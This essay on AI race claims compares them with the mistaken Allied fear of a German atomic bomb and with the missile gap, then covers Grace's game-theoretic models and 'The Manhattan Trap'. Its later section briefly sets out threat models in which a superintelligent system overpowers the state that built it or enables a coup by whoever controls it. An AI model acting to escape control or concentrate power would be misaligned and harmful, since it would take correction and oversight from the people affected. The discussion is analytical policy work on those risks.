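# The Mistaken Race for the Atomic Bomb as a Warning about AI Race Claims

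## What the Allies feared about a German bomb and what they found

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first. When Allied investigators reached the German laboratories, they found no project of comparable scale. Some writers on artificial intelligence, including Haydn Belfield, see this as a warning for their field, where many people now speak of a race between the United States and China.

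A *race premise* is the belief that a rival is actively pursuing the same decisive technology and may get it first. A *sprint project* is a crash programme that takes a large share of national resources. The Manhattan Project, which produced the American bomb, took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. In the AI debate, the technology is either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

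### Why the fear was reasonable

Nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, was discovered in Berlin. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, their colleague until she fled Germany that summer, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. Splitting releases energy, and if it also frees more than one neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei and keep the reaction going. The Hungarian-born physicist Leó Szilárd had patented the idea of such a chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element could sustain one.

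Germany also organised early. Physicists formed the first Uranverein, or "Uranium Club", in April 1939, and the Army Ordnance Office took over the work when war broke out in September. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a study of American atomic intelligence, describes other news that reached the United States. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. The physicist Peter Debye, who arrived in January 1940, reported that he had lost control of his Berlin institute and that nearly every German expert on the subject now went in and out of it. Germany's conquests then gave it a heavy-water plant in Norway, stocks of Congolese uranium ore in Belgium, and the laboratories of Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris.

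Many of the scientists who worried most had trained in Germany and knew the scientists they would be competing against. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, toured American universities in the summer of 1939. Old friends at several of them begged him to stay, but he went home, and most of them concluded that he would help Germany in the coming war.

Szilárd drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that August, and Albert Einstein signed it. It described a bomb that could arrive by boat and might destroy a whole port, and it closed with a warning about German research. Roosevelt responded by appointing an advisory committee, but the first appropriation was $6,000, and by November 1941 the government had spent only about $300,000.

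Physics moved the Allied effort along. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum showing that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of the element, could produce an enormous explosion. A British government committee took up the idea and by July 1941 judged a bomb feasible. Roosevelt approved a larger American effort in October 1941, after his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, brought him the British findings. In June 1942 he agreed to move from experiment to production, and in September Brigadier General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project.

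The alarm peaked that same summer. Houghton attributes the timing to new American calculations, which made a bomb look nearer and more powerful, and to the scientists' assumption that Germany had already made the same progress. The chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Eugene Wigner each estimated Germany's schedule from what they knew of the American one. Arthur Compton, who supervised the early bomb work, wrote to Bush in June that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

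The Allies had very little direct evidence of a German bomb. A son of the physicist Friedrich Dessauer told an acquaintance that Germany had a chain reaction going. The acquaintance told Szilárd, who wrote to Compton. Six weeks later Compton was citing "apparently reliable information" that Germany had a chain reaction. This was probably the same rumour, which was false. Some of the scientists expected Hitler to drop radioactive material on Chicago on Christmas Day 1942 and sent their families to the country.

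### What Germany decided in 1942

By then Germany had already turned away from building a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reconstructs how this happened and finds that Hitler played little part. Houghton repeats a version of the more dramatic popular account, in which Hitler weighed up the bomb and chose rockets.

In December 1941, when the Russian campaign was going badly, the German authorities ordered a halt to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war. The Army Ordnance Office reviewed the uranium work at a conference in February 1942 and decided to return it to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. The army's report for the conference put a working reactor first, then its possible uses in driving ships and supplying power. It put an explosive last, with prospects that nobody could yet assess.

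Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, met Heisenberg and other physicists in Berlin in June. They told him that a bomb was possible in principle but years away. Speer later recalled an estimate of three to four years, too long to affect the war. He concluded that a bomb was futile, declined to revive the idea after the army's withdrawal, and backed the V-2 rocket. Hitler heard of the matter only in passing, about two weeks later, and never received a serious proposal to build a bomb.

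Popp and colleagues argue that there was no proposal because nobody in Germany had written an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The Uranverein did no work on fast neutrons in uranium-235, and Heisenberg's account of an explosive filled half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. An easier route had opened in June 1940, when the American physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published evidence that uranium hit by neutrons turns into a new, long-lived element. This was plutonium, which a reactor could breed and chemists could separate. The February 1942 report praised plutonium's promise, but the technical pages show no work on it.

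By the same analysis, a uranium bomb was beyond wartime Germany. The American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which concentrated uranium-235, were using close to 1% of all US electricity by the end of the war, and a German copy would have been an easy target for bombers. With luck, Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready by 1944 if it had begun a sprint in mid-1940, but it had just beaten France and saw no need to hurry. By 1942 the shortages were severe. The country's entire wartime output of uranium metal, about 13,700 kg, would not have filled the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge once. The army had drafted many physicists, and the V-2 programme alone eventually used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers.

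Historians still argue about the German scientists' intentions. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, holds that they were working on a weapons programme and knew it. Popp and colleagues hold that the work never went beyond exploratory science. The dispute matters less to the premise of a race than its intensity suggests, because both sides agree that the German state made no industrial effort. Walker writes in another article, reproduced in The Velvet Rocket's *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009), that Germany's leaders "did not really try".

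From early 1939 Szilárd pressed fellow physicists to keep fission results out of the journals, and Katja Grace examined whether his effort slowed Germany in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The best-known argument that it did concerns the moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. American physicists used graphite and kept their measurements secret. The Germans measured their own graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and chose scarce heavy water instead. Historians long thought the German measurement was a mistake that an American publication would have exposed. Popp and colleagues cite newer work that finds the measurement was correct, since German graphite contained more impurities.

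If the Americans had published their figure, the Germans might still have looked for cleaner graphite, so the secrecy may have hindered them. But it cannot explain why they had no bomb project, since the paper that pointed to plutonium was published and the Uranverein did nothing with it.

Whether Germany knew it had a rival is harder to establish. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found very little published on the question and cautioned that the absence of a German bomb is not strong evidence that Germany didn't know.

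### The Alsos Mission

In December 1942 Bush told the Secretary of War that "almost no real information is available" about German progress. He guessed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Over the summer he had tried to locate the German plants by studying power supplies and cooling water, but by late September he had accepted that this was not working. Two physicists, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, had proposed kidnapping Heisenberg in Zurich.

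In September 1943 General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, asked Groves to take over all foreign atomic intelligence. According to Houghton, the new method was to look for scientists. Germany could hide a factory among other war plants, but a bomb project of any size would need most of the country's few leading nuclear scientists. Horace Calvert, an intelligence officer in London, compiled their addresses from physics journals, newspapers and talks with refugees. He also had aerial photographs taken of the Czech uranium mine to estimate its output from the piles of ore outside. The Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists under Colonel Boris Pash, would then follow the armies, seize laboratories and question whoever was there.

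Its first trip, to southern Italy in the winter of 1943–44, produced hearsay. When Rome fell in June 1944, Pash went straight to the physicist Edoardo Amaldi's home. Amaldi and his colleague Gian Carlo Wick had done no atomic work for Germany, and they suspected that a German bomb would take at least a decade, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Their opinion was informed, but the Germans had kept them at a distance.

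The mission by then had a scientific chief, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who knew many of the German scientists personally. He called himself "expendable" because he didn't know how far the American bomb had got and so could not betray its progress if captured. In Paris in August he questioned Joliot-Curie, who described visits from German nuclear officials but could not say how far their work had gone.

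In November 1944, the Allies found papers in Strasbourg left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest collaborators, who had worked at the university there. The papers showed that the German programme was still at the experimental stage. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Goudsmit concluded Germany had "no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" within a reasonable time.

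Pash's men confirmed this in the spring of 1945. According to an account published by Big Think, they reached the southern German town of Haigerloch on 23 April and found an experimental reactor in a cave below a castle, with uranium and heavy water buried nearby. The reactor held about 1,400 kg of heavy water and had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved in December 1942. Alsos collected some 400 secret German reports and found no sign that Germany had begun even the preliminary stages of developing a bomb.

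The British interned ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and used hidden microphones to record their conversations. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, include their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg said that he had "always known" a bomb was possible with uranium-235 and fast neutrons, yet he had not tried to calculate the critical mass, the amount of material that a bomb needs. Walker has attributed his muddled remarks to "temporary confusion", while Popp and colleagues attribute them to ignorance in a man whose job had been to design a reactor. A physicist who had led a serious bomb project would have known the critical mass.

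### The two programmes compared

Popp and colleagues also collected figures that show how far apart the two efforts were.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion | about 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) |
| People | about 125,000 at the peak | scientists at nine main institutes, numbering in the dozens |
| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in the Oak Ridge pilot reactor alone | about 13,700 kg produced in the whole war |
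| First self-sustaining chain reaction | December 1942 | never |
| Bombs by August 1945 | four, including the test device | none |

Germany could find money for a weapon its leaders believed in. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, about two hundred times the budget of the uranium project. Heisenberg later repeated a remark that the Americans had spent more on investigating the German project than Germany had spent on it.

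In *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), the German historian Rainer Karlsch challenged this picture by arguing that a separate group had tested a nuclear device in March 1945. Physics World reported eyewitness accounts of several hundred deaths among prisoners and the later discovery of an undated drawing of a nuclear weapon, but said it was unclear whether the device had worked as intended. However, Germany had no working reactor to make plutonium and had not enriched a useful quantity of uranium. The drawing, made after the war in Europe ended, does not show that Germany had enough material for a bomb. Popp and colleagues also dismiss the design that Karlsch describes, which relied on fusion, as physically impossible.

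### When the Allies had reason to know

Some British scientists were reassured early. Peierls went through German physics journals during the first years of the war and found leading physicists publishing on a wide range of subjects. Since they did not seem busy building a bomb, he concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, a fellow émigré, surveyed the latest journals and again found little to alarm them. Popp and colleagues count some 500 German papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and argue that experienced readers could deduce a good deal from them.

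*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018) presents Peter Watson's stronger claim that sharing intelligence about German heavy water supplies might have prevented the Manhattan Project. By the summer of 1942, an informant at the Norwegian plant had told the British that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. Watson takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental.

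The Allies may have had an even better source in Paul Rosbaud, a spy for the British secret service MI6, who is supposed to have reported the German decision to give up on a bomb. The story comes from a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, and the conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* describes its documentation as thin.

Watson's inference goes too far. In the summer of 1942 the American work was also still small-scale laboratory research, and a German agent who counted deliveries to Chicago or Berkeley could have drawn the same reassuring conclusion just before the American crash programme began. By late 1942 the British had good grounds for thinking that no German crash programme existed, but no grounds for ruling out one in 1943.

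Little of this reassurance reached the Americans, as Bush's report that December shows. The two intelligence services began regular exchanges only in the winter of 1943–44, and Groves preferred taking information to giving it. The Americans also interpreted the same signs differently. According to Houghton, they knew a lot about German rockets but almost nothing about German uranium work, and they attributed the lack of information to exceptional secrecy. When German physicists published on isotope separation, a subject that American censors kept out of print, American analysts suspected a trick. By that reasoning, neither silence nor publication could count as evidence against the premise that they were in a race with Germany.

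In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was still unsure how far the Germans had progressed. A German paper he had seen looked far behind the American work, but he warned that the Germans might be feigning ignorance.

For the American leadership, the turning point was therefore Strasbourg, in November 1944. Preston (2017) puts it later, shortly before Germany's surrender, which is closer to when the Allies had final proof that there was no German bomb than to when they had good reason to believe it. Houghton finds that Groves's organisation persuaded the country's scientific, military and political leaders that there would be no German bomb. Most of the people building the American bomb worked under rules that kept them to their own task, and they heard such news late or by chance.

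### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined out of fear of a German bomb. He came to suspect that this reason no longer held, but he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had abandoned the project long before, he decided that his presence was "no longer justified", in words that the biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes. He resigned and went back to England.

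Rotblat's 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project" gives the reasons his colleagues offered for staying. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

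According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes, the bomb's intended target gradually shifted from Germany to Japan, and its purpose from deterrence to a first strike. Given that shift, Szilárd's later opposition was not a change of heart. Popp and colleagues judge that by 1944 so much money and effort had gone into the project that stopping it was out of the question, and the war in the Pacific was still going on when Germany surrendered.

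Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Before he left, security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. He was under orders not to tell the other scientists why he was leaving.

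## The argument from the German mistake to AI

Daniel Ellsberg is best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Before that he worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he compared the fear of a German bomb with a later false alarm that he himself had believed.

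### Ellsberg and the missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted of mass-producing missiles. Ellsberg recalls Air Force and CIA predictions that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. He and his colleagues at RAND feared that such a force could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. They believed they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent".

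Guesses about the number of Soviet missiles still varied widely in 1961. In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg put the CIA's figure at about 120 and the State Department's at about 160. The head of Strategic Air Command, Thomas Power, believed there were 1,000. The Army and Navy thought there were only "a few", and Ellsberg heard Air Force colleagues call that treasonous. In September, after satellites had photographed all the likely sites, Ellsberg learned at the Pentagon that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with about forty for the United States.

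The number four comes from Ellsberg. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the official estimate for that month as 10 to 25 launchers, with the low end allowing for only a few that could fire. The agencies had estimated 50 to 100 in June. Air Force intelligence dissented from the new figure and held to about 50. The United States was ahead on every estimate except the Air Force's.

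Ellsberg reasoned from this that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the three years since its first tests and had chosen not to. For him, that "virtually demolished" the idea that it was bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. The intelligence agencies read the same evidence more cautiously. They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model, but still wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. A later estimate, also published by the US State Department, put 105 to 120 Soviet launchers in operation by October 1963.

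The missile gap was a different kind of error from the error about Germany, because the Soviet Union did build ICBMs, but later and more slowly than the Americans feared.

### Belfield's argument about AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took up Ellsberg's pair of cases in 2022 and applied them to AI. Belfield and Christian Ruhl made a shorter version of the case in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published that July. The argument has five steps:

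1. Well-informed and well-meaning experts come to believe that a dangerous rival is running a sprint project.
2. They press their own government to start one, and they work on it. Without them it would probably not happen, or not so soon.
3. The rival is not in fact sprinting.
4. The main effect of their work is therefore to hasten a dangerous technology.
5. AI experts could come to believe the same thing about China, and act in the same way.

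This argument leaves open whether China is racing. Belfield worries that AI researchers might one day decide that an opponent has a real chance, say more than 10%, of reaching AGI first, and call for a sprint in response. If that sprint took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, it would have cost about $84 billion a year when Belfield wrote.

Belfield argues that even the people most worried about AI, many of whom have warned against racing for years, could make this mistake. Szilárd had spent years trying to keep the chain reaction secret, and Ellsberg had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, but believing in a rival changed what their principles seemed to require. Belfield also finds RAND in the late 1950s uncomfortably familiar. Its analysts worked seventy-hour weeks and believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and a young colleague skipped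 the generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions.

In the mid-1950s American intelligence also wrongly credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, a mistake known as the "bomber gap". The Soviet Union had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956, while the American fleet grew to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons. Partly for that reason it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had already closed the American one.

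Such errors may be more likely with AI than they were with missiles, because software is harder to count. Belfield and Ruhl also cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so lure others into chasing abilities that nobody has.

### How a false race premise does harm

The clearest harm from a mistaken race is that the technology arrives sooner. Belfield thinks it plausible that the Manhattan Project brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile gap brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by about five years. No other country had a serious bomb project during the war, and a government at peace would have struggled to justify spending so much on an unproven weapon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its spies had obtained the American design, so the test does not show that other countries would soon have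 built one without the Manhattan Project. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, Stalin would have been dead, and Belfield suggests that international control might have had a better chance.

Nobody can test this claim, but a decade looks like the high end. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts five powers that worked towards a bomb during the war. A later project could also have been cheaper, because the Americans built two kinds of bomb in parallel and, by Ord's accounting, the plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium route. The Cold War would also have supplied a motive unrelated to Germany.

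On the other hand, the American effort could easily have stalled. Lyman Briggs, who ran the early uranium committee, filed away the decisive British report without showing it to his scientists, and little happened until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before Groves took over and $1.8 billion in the next three. A delay of several years is plausible, but there is no good reason to put it at ten years.

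Secrecy can then keep the mistake from being corrected. Ellsberg heard about the four missiles only through a breach of security, and he could not tell RAND, where just a handful of people had clearance to know about the satellites. Dissenters without satellite pictures were easy to dismiss, because everyone's estimate seemed to serve a budget. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode by Bird and Bird, describes the forecasts made in 1960 of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have by mid-1961, all of which were too high. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, expected about 200, the Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between.

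American secrecy was only part of the problem, because Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's bluffing had created the gap in knowledge. To show that there was no large missile force, analysts needed pictures of every place where one might be hidden, but President Eisenhower had stopped spy flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy to avoid provoking Moscow. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photography than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane.

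A sprint can also continue after the reason for it has gone. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat had ended, and the missile programme continued in the same way. Ellsberg recalls that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought he could justify about 400 missiles, enough to "pretty well annihilate" the Soviet Union, but expected to be impeached if he went below 1,000. The United States chose 1,000. An official group reviewed the plans in the light of the new estimates and found that the American force would be large enough, but according to one of its members, Raymond Garthoff, nobody asked whether it would be too large.

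Finally, a one-sided race may produce a real competitor. The Manhattan Project gave Soviet intelligence something to steal, and by one Soviet estimate the stolen material came to 10,000 typed pages. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned from it that a reactor could run on natural uranium and breed plutonium for a bomb, neither of which they had worked out for themselves. Ord reports the common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Hiroshima then showed every government that a bomb was possible, which had been one of the most valuable secrets. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* applies this to AI by challenging people who want to beat China to AGI to say what they would do after their success had shown China that AGI was possible and worth any sacrifice.

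But "create" is too strong for the Soviet case. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, and Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if spies had not brought him a blueprint. The American rush to build a bomb sped up an existing competitor, though not the one the scientists had feared.

### How to tell whether a rival is sprinting

Belfield concludes that experts should make sure they are actually in a race, be careful when people insist on secrecy, and not give up their power too easily. Governments needed the physicists before the Manhattan Project began, but once it was running, Bush told them to leave policy alone, and Szilárd's July 1945 petition about the use of the bomb never reached President Truman. Scientists who want a say over a sprint probably have to use their influence before it starts.

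For the first lesson, Belfield suggests several signs to watch for. Top researchers may "go dark" and stop publishing. Outsiders may be able to track the location and use of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Government budgets leave traces, and spies or hackers may learn what a rival's officials and researchers are doing.

The record of such signs in the nuclear case is encouraging up to a point. Peierls saw that German physicists were still publishing and correctly inferred that Germany had no crash programme. Soviet physicists correctly inferred that the Americans had a crash programme when they noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals.

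Tracking physical inputs worked less well, because the analysts did not believe what they found. In 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity, in that quantity, had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the CIA's analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for this.

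### Objections to the analogy

Belfield concedes the most obvious objection, that the scientists of 1942 made the right decision given what they knew. He and Ruhl write that the scientists were "surely right" to lead the sprint. Ord agrees and adds that, even in hindsight, a German bomb was a serious threat. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known "that the Germans would not succeed", but he could not have known, so his later regret does not count against the decision. Belfield and Ruhl reply that the scientists' good judgement is why information is so valuable, because better intelligence in 1942 could have spared them the choice.

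That reply is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Belfield's first lesson, that experts should be "highly confident" of a rival sprint before they join or call for one. Nobody in 1942 could meet that standard, so the scientists should have held back. The two positions are consistent only if AI differs from the bomb in a way that justifies more caution, which it may. Ord notes that the world is not on the brink of total war, and waiting a year to find out is much less dangerous in peacetime than it was in 1942.

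Critics can also point to the opposite error, underestimating a rival. In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years to build a bomb, and by November he was telling the Senate it would need 15 to 20 if it worked in complete secrecy. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was "a bad guess". On 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its estimate that mid-1953 was the most probable date, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

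Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that people with more access to secrets tended to guess later dates for the first Soviet bomb, and so were less accurate. Groves knew he controlled 97% of the world's known uranium and overrated that advantage. He also failed to consider how hard Stalin would push a ruined economy. The National Security Archive adds that American analysts still did not know how deeply spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project.

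Belfield acknowledges such cases. They do not refute the argument, but they show that it gives no reason to assume a rival is standing still. Both errors arose partly because Americans judged a rival's progress by their own. In 1942 American scientists did this with Germany and overestimated its progress. After the war, as Steury shows, the CIA used the American timetable as its framework for the Soviet programme and underestimated how fast it was moving. Anyone who judges Chinese AI laboratories by what American ones are doing could make either mistake.

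A harder objection is that the two mistakes may not be equally harmful. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, observes that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the rival is sprinting, *L* is the loss that a sprint would prevent if it is, and *H* is the harm that a sprint would do if it isn't. A sprint is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. If the loss is nine times the harm, a sprint is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%. For someone who thought Hitler might get a monopoly on atomic weapons, even a small chance was enough to justify a sprint.

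The case for waiting therefore depends on *H*. Belfield thinks *H* is very large for AGI, because a sprint would produce the technology before anyone had solved its safety problems. If a needless sprint would do as much harm as losing to a rival, the break-even probability rises to 50%. People who think that AI is fairly safe, or that Chinese control of it would be catastrophic, will put the break-even probability much lower, and the history of the bomb cannot settle that disagreement. The history does support spending a good deal on finding out what *p* is, since either mistake would be far worse than the expense of even a large intelligence effort.

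Belfield chose two or three cases because they were false alarms, so they cannot show how often claims of a race are wrong. Belfield mentions the naval race of the early 1900s as a possible case where intelligence about a rival was right, and nobody has compiled a full list of race claims and checked each one. The missile gap is not even a clear false alarm, given the Soviet launchers of 1963. Belfield and Ruhl do not estimate how often race claims are wrong, and they say that not all sprints are mistaken. Their cases do show that very able people, with access to secret intelligence and strong reasons to get the answer right, can be wrong about whether they are in a race.

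## Why racing may be a mistake even against a real rival

Belfield asks whether the rival is really racing. Even if it is, a state may do better by not racing. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who also wrote the 2015 report on Szilárd, has made this case about AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman have also made it, in work beginning with *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

Neither Grace's argument nor Katzke and Futerman's relies on the fear of Germany having been a mistake, though readers could easily take both for versions of that argument. Grace asks whether the incentives reward speed. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of a race but argue that racing defeats its own purpose. Grace's essays on AI races mention Szilárd only as an example of how scientists can withhold publications. In her 2015 report, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes it, she examined whether Szilárd had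 foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger, not whether the fear of Germany was a mistake.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but that would not make it a chess tournament. Similarly, companies and governments may be rushing to build AI even though rushing does not serve their interests. Grace compares them to cities that each haul a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. People use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiation as hopeless, but both arguments fail if rushing does not serve the racers' interests.

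### Grace's games

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race in which two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player who builds alone spends 1 and takes 10 from the other, ending up with 9 while the other ends up with −10. If both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

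Grace then supposes that AI destroys everything if anyone builds it. Each player loses 10, and builders also lose what they spend on building. In this game, no player should build, even if a rival does. Her last simple game combines this one with the arms race. AI destroys everything with some probability, and otherwise the players carry on with the arms race. The table gives one player's average payoff.

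| Chance of doom | Building alone | Both building | Holding back while the other builds | Neither building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Grace works out the 50% case, and the same arithmetic works for any chance of doom, *d*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*d*, against 0 if neither side builds. If the other side builds, building too yields −1 − 10*d*, against −10 for holding back. Below *d* = 0.45, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side should do what the other does, and above 0.9 neither should build.

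The middle range is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it thinks the other is likely enough to race. The greater the danger, the higher that likelihood must be. At a 50% chance of doom, building is the better choice if the other side is more than 20% likely to build, and at a 75% chance of doom, the threshold is 80%.

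These games are a weaker argument against racing a real rival than they may seem, because throughout the middle range, a state that knows its rival is building should build too. Grace uses a more complicated model to describe a case where restraint is the better choice even when a state knows its rival is building. In that model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and part of each side's safety work also helps the other.

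In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and is a little more likely to use its victory badly. Half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. A player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose, but Grace finds that this is still the best choice because it brings the winner halfway to full safety. That is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety work.

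That result depends on the rival using the safety work and on its victory being tolerable. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to be a catastrophe would reject the second condition. Grace calls these models flawed and claims only that the right speed is far from obvious. In a 2023 article for Time, she listed what the answer depends on, including how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster. She also suggested replacing the image of a race with that of a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because somebody clumsier might sprint first.

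### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and ask what else those assumptions imply.

They identify two assumptions. The first is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower all others, including by defeating their nuclear deterrents. This requires a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could otherwise keep up or stop the project. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Without that understanding, a rival would have no reason to race.

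On those assumptions, an American project would look to China like a threat to its existence. China might respond with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and find fault with each:

- China might not understand what ASI means, but then it would not be racing.
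- The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide.
- China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, as Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb, the American lead will not last. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that the racers' own assumptions make it both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. The sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop new ways to control it, and a race would draw researchers away from that work.

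Even a perfectly obedient system would give extraordinary power to whoever gave it orders. The company, project leader or agency in charge would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts that the United States would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. A secret crash programme might therefore end the liberal democracy that many people want America to protect by winning the race.

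Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they have doubts about the danger of a preventive war. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligent system may dismiss the idea as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

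This objection also weakens the case for racing, because a Chinese government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not race to build it any more than it will go to war over it.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to people who accept both assumptions. A government that wants better AI for economic growth or ordinary military improvements can reject the premise of a sudden, decisive advantage, and then most of the argument no longer applies. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and they distinguish a race to ASI from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead of China in technology, which they do not oppose.

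### How much trust restraint requires

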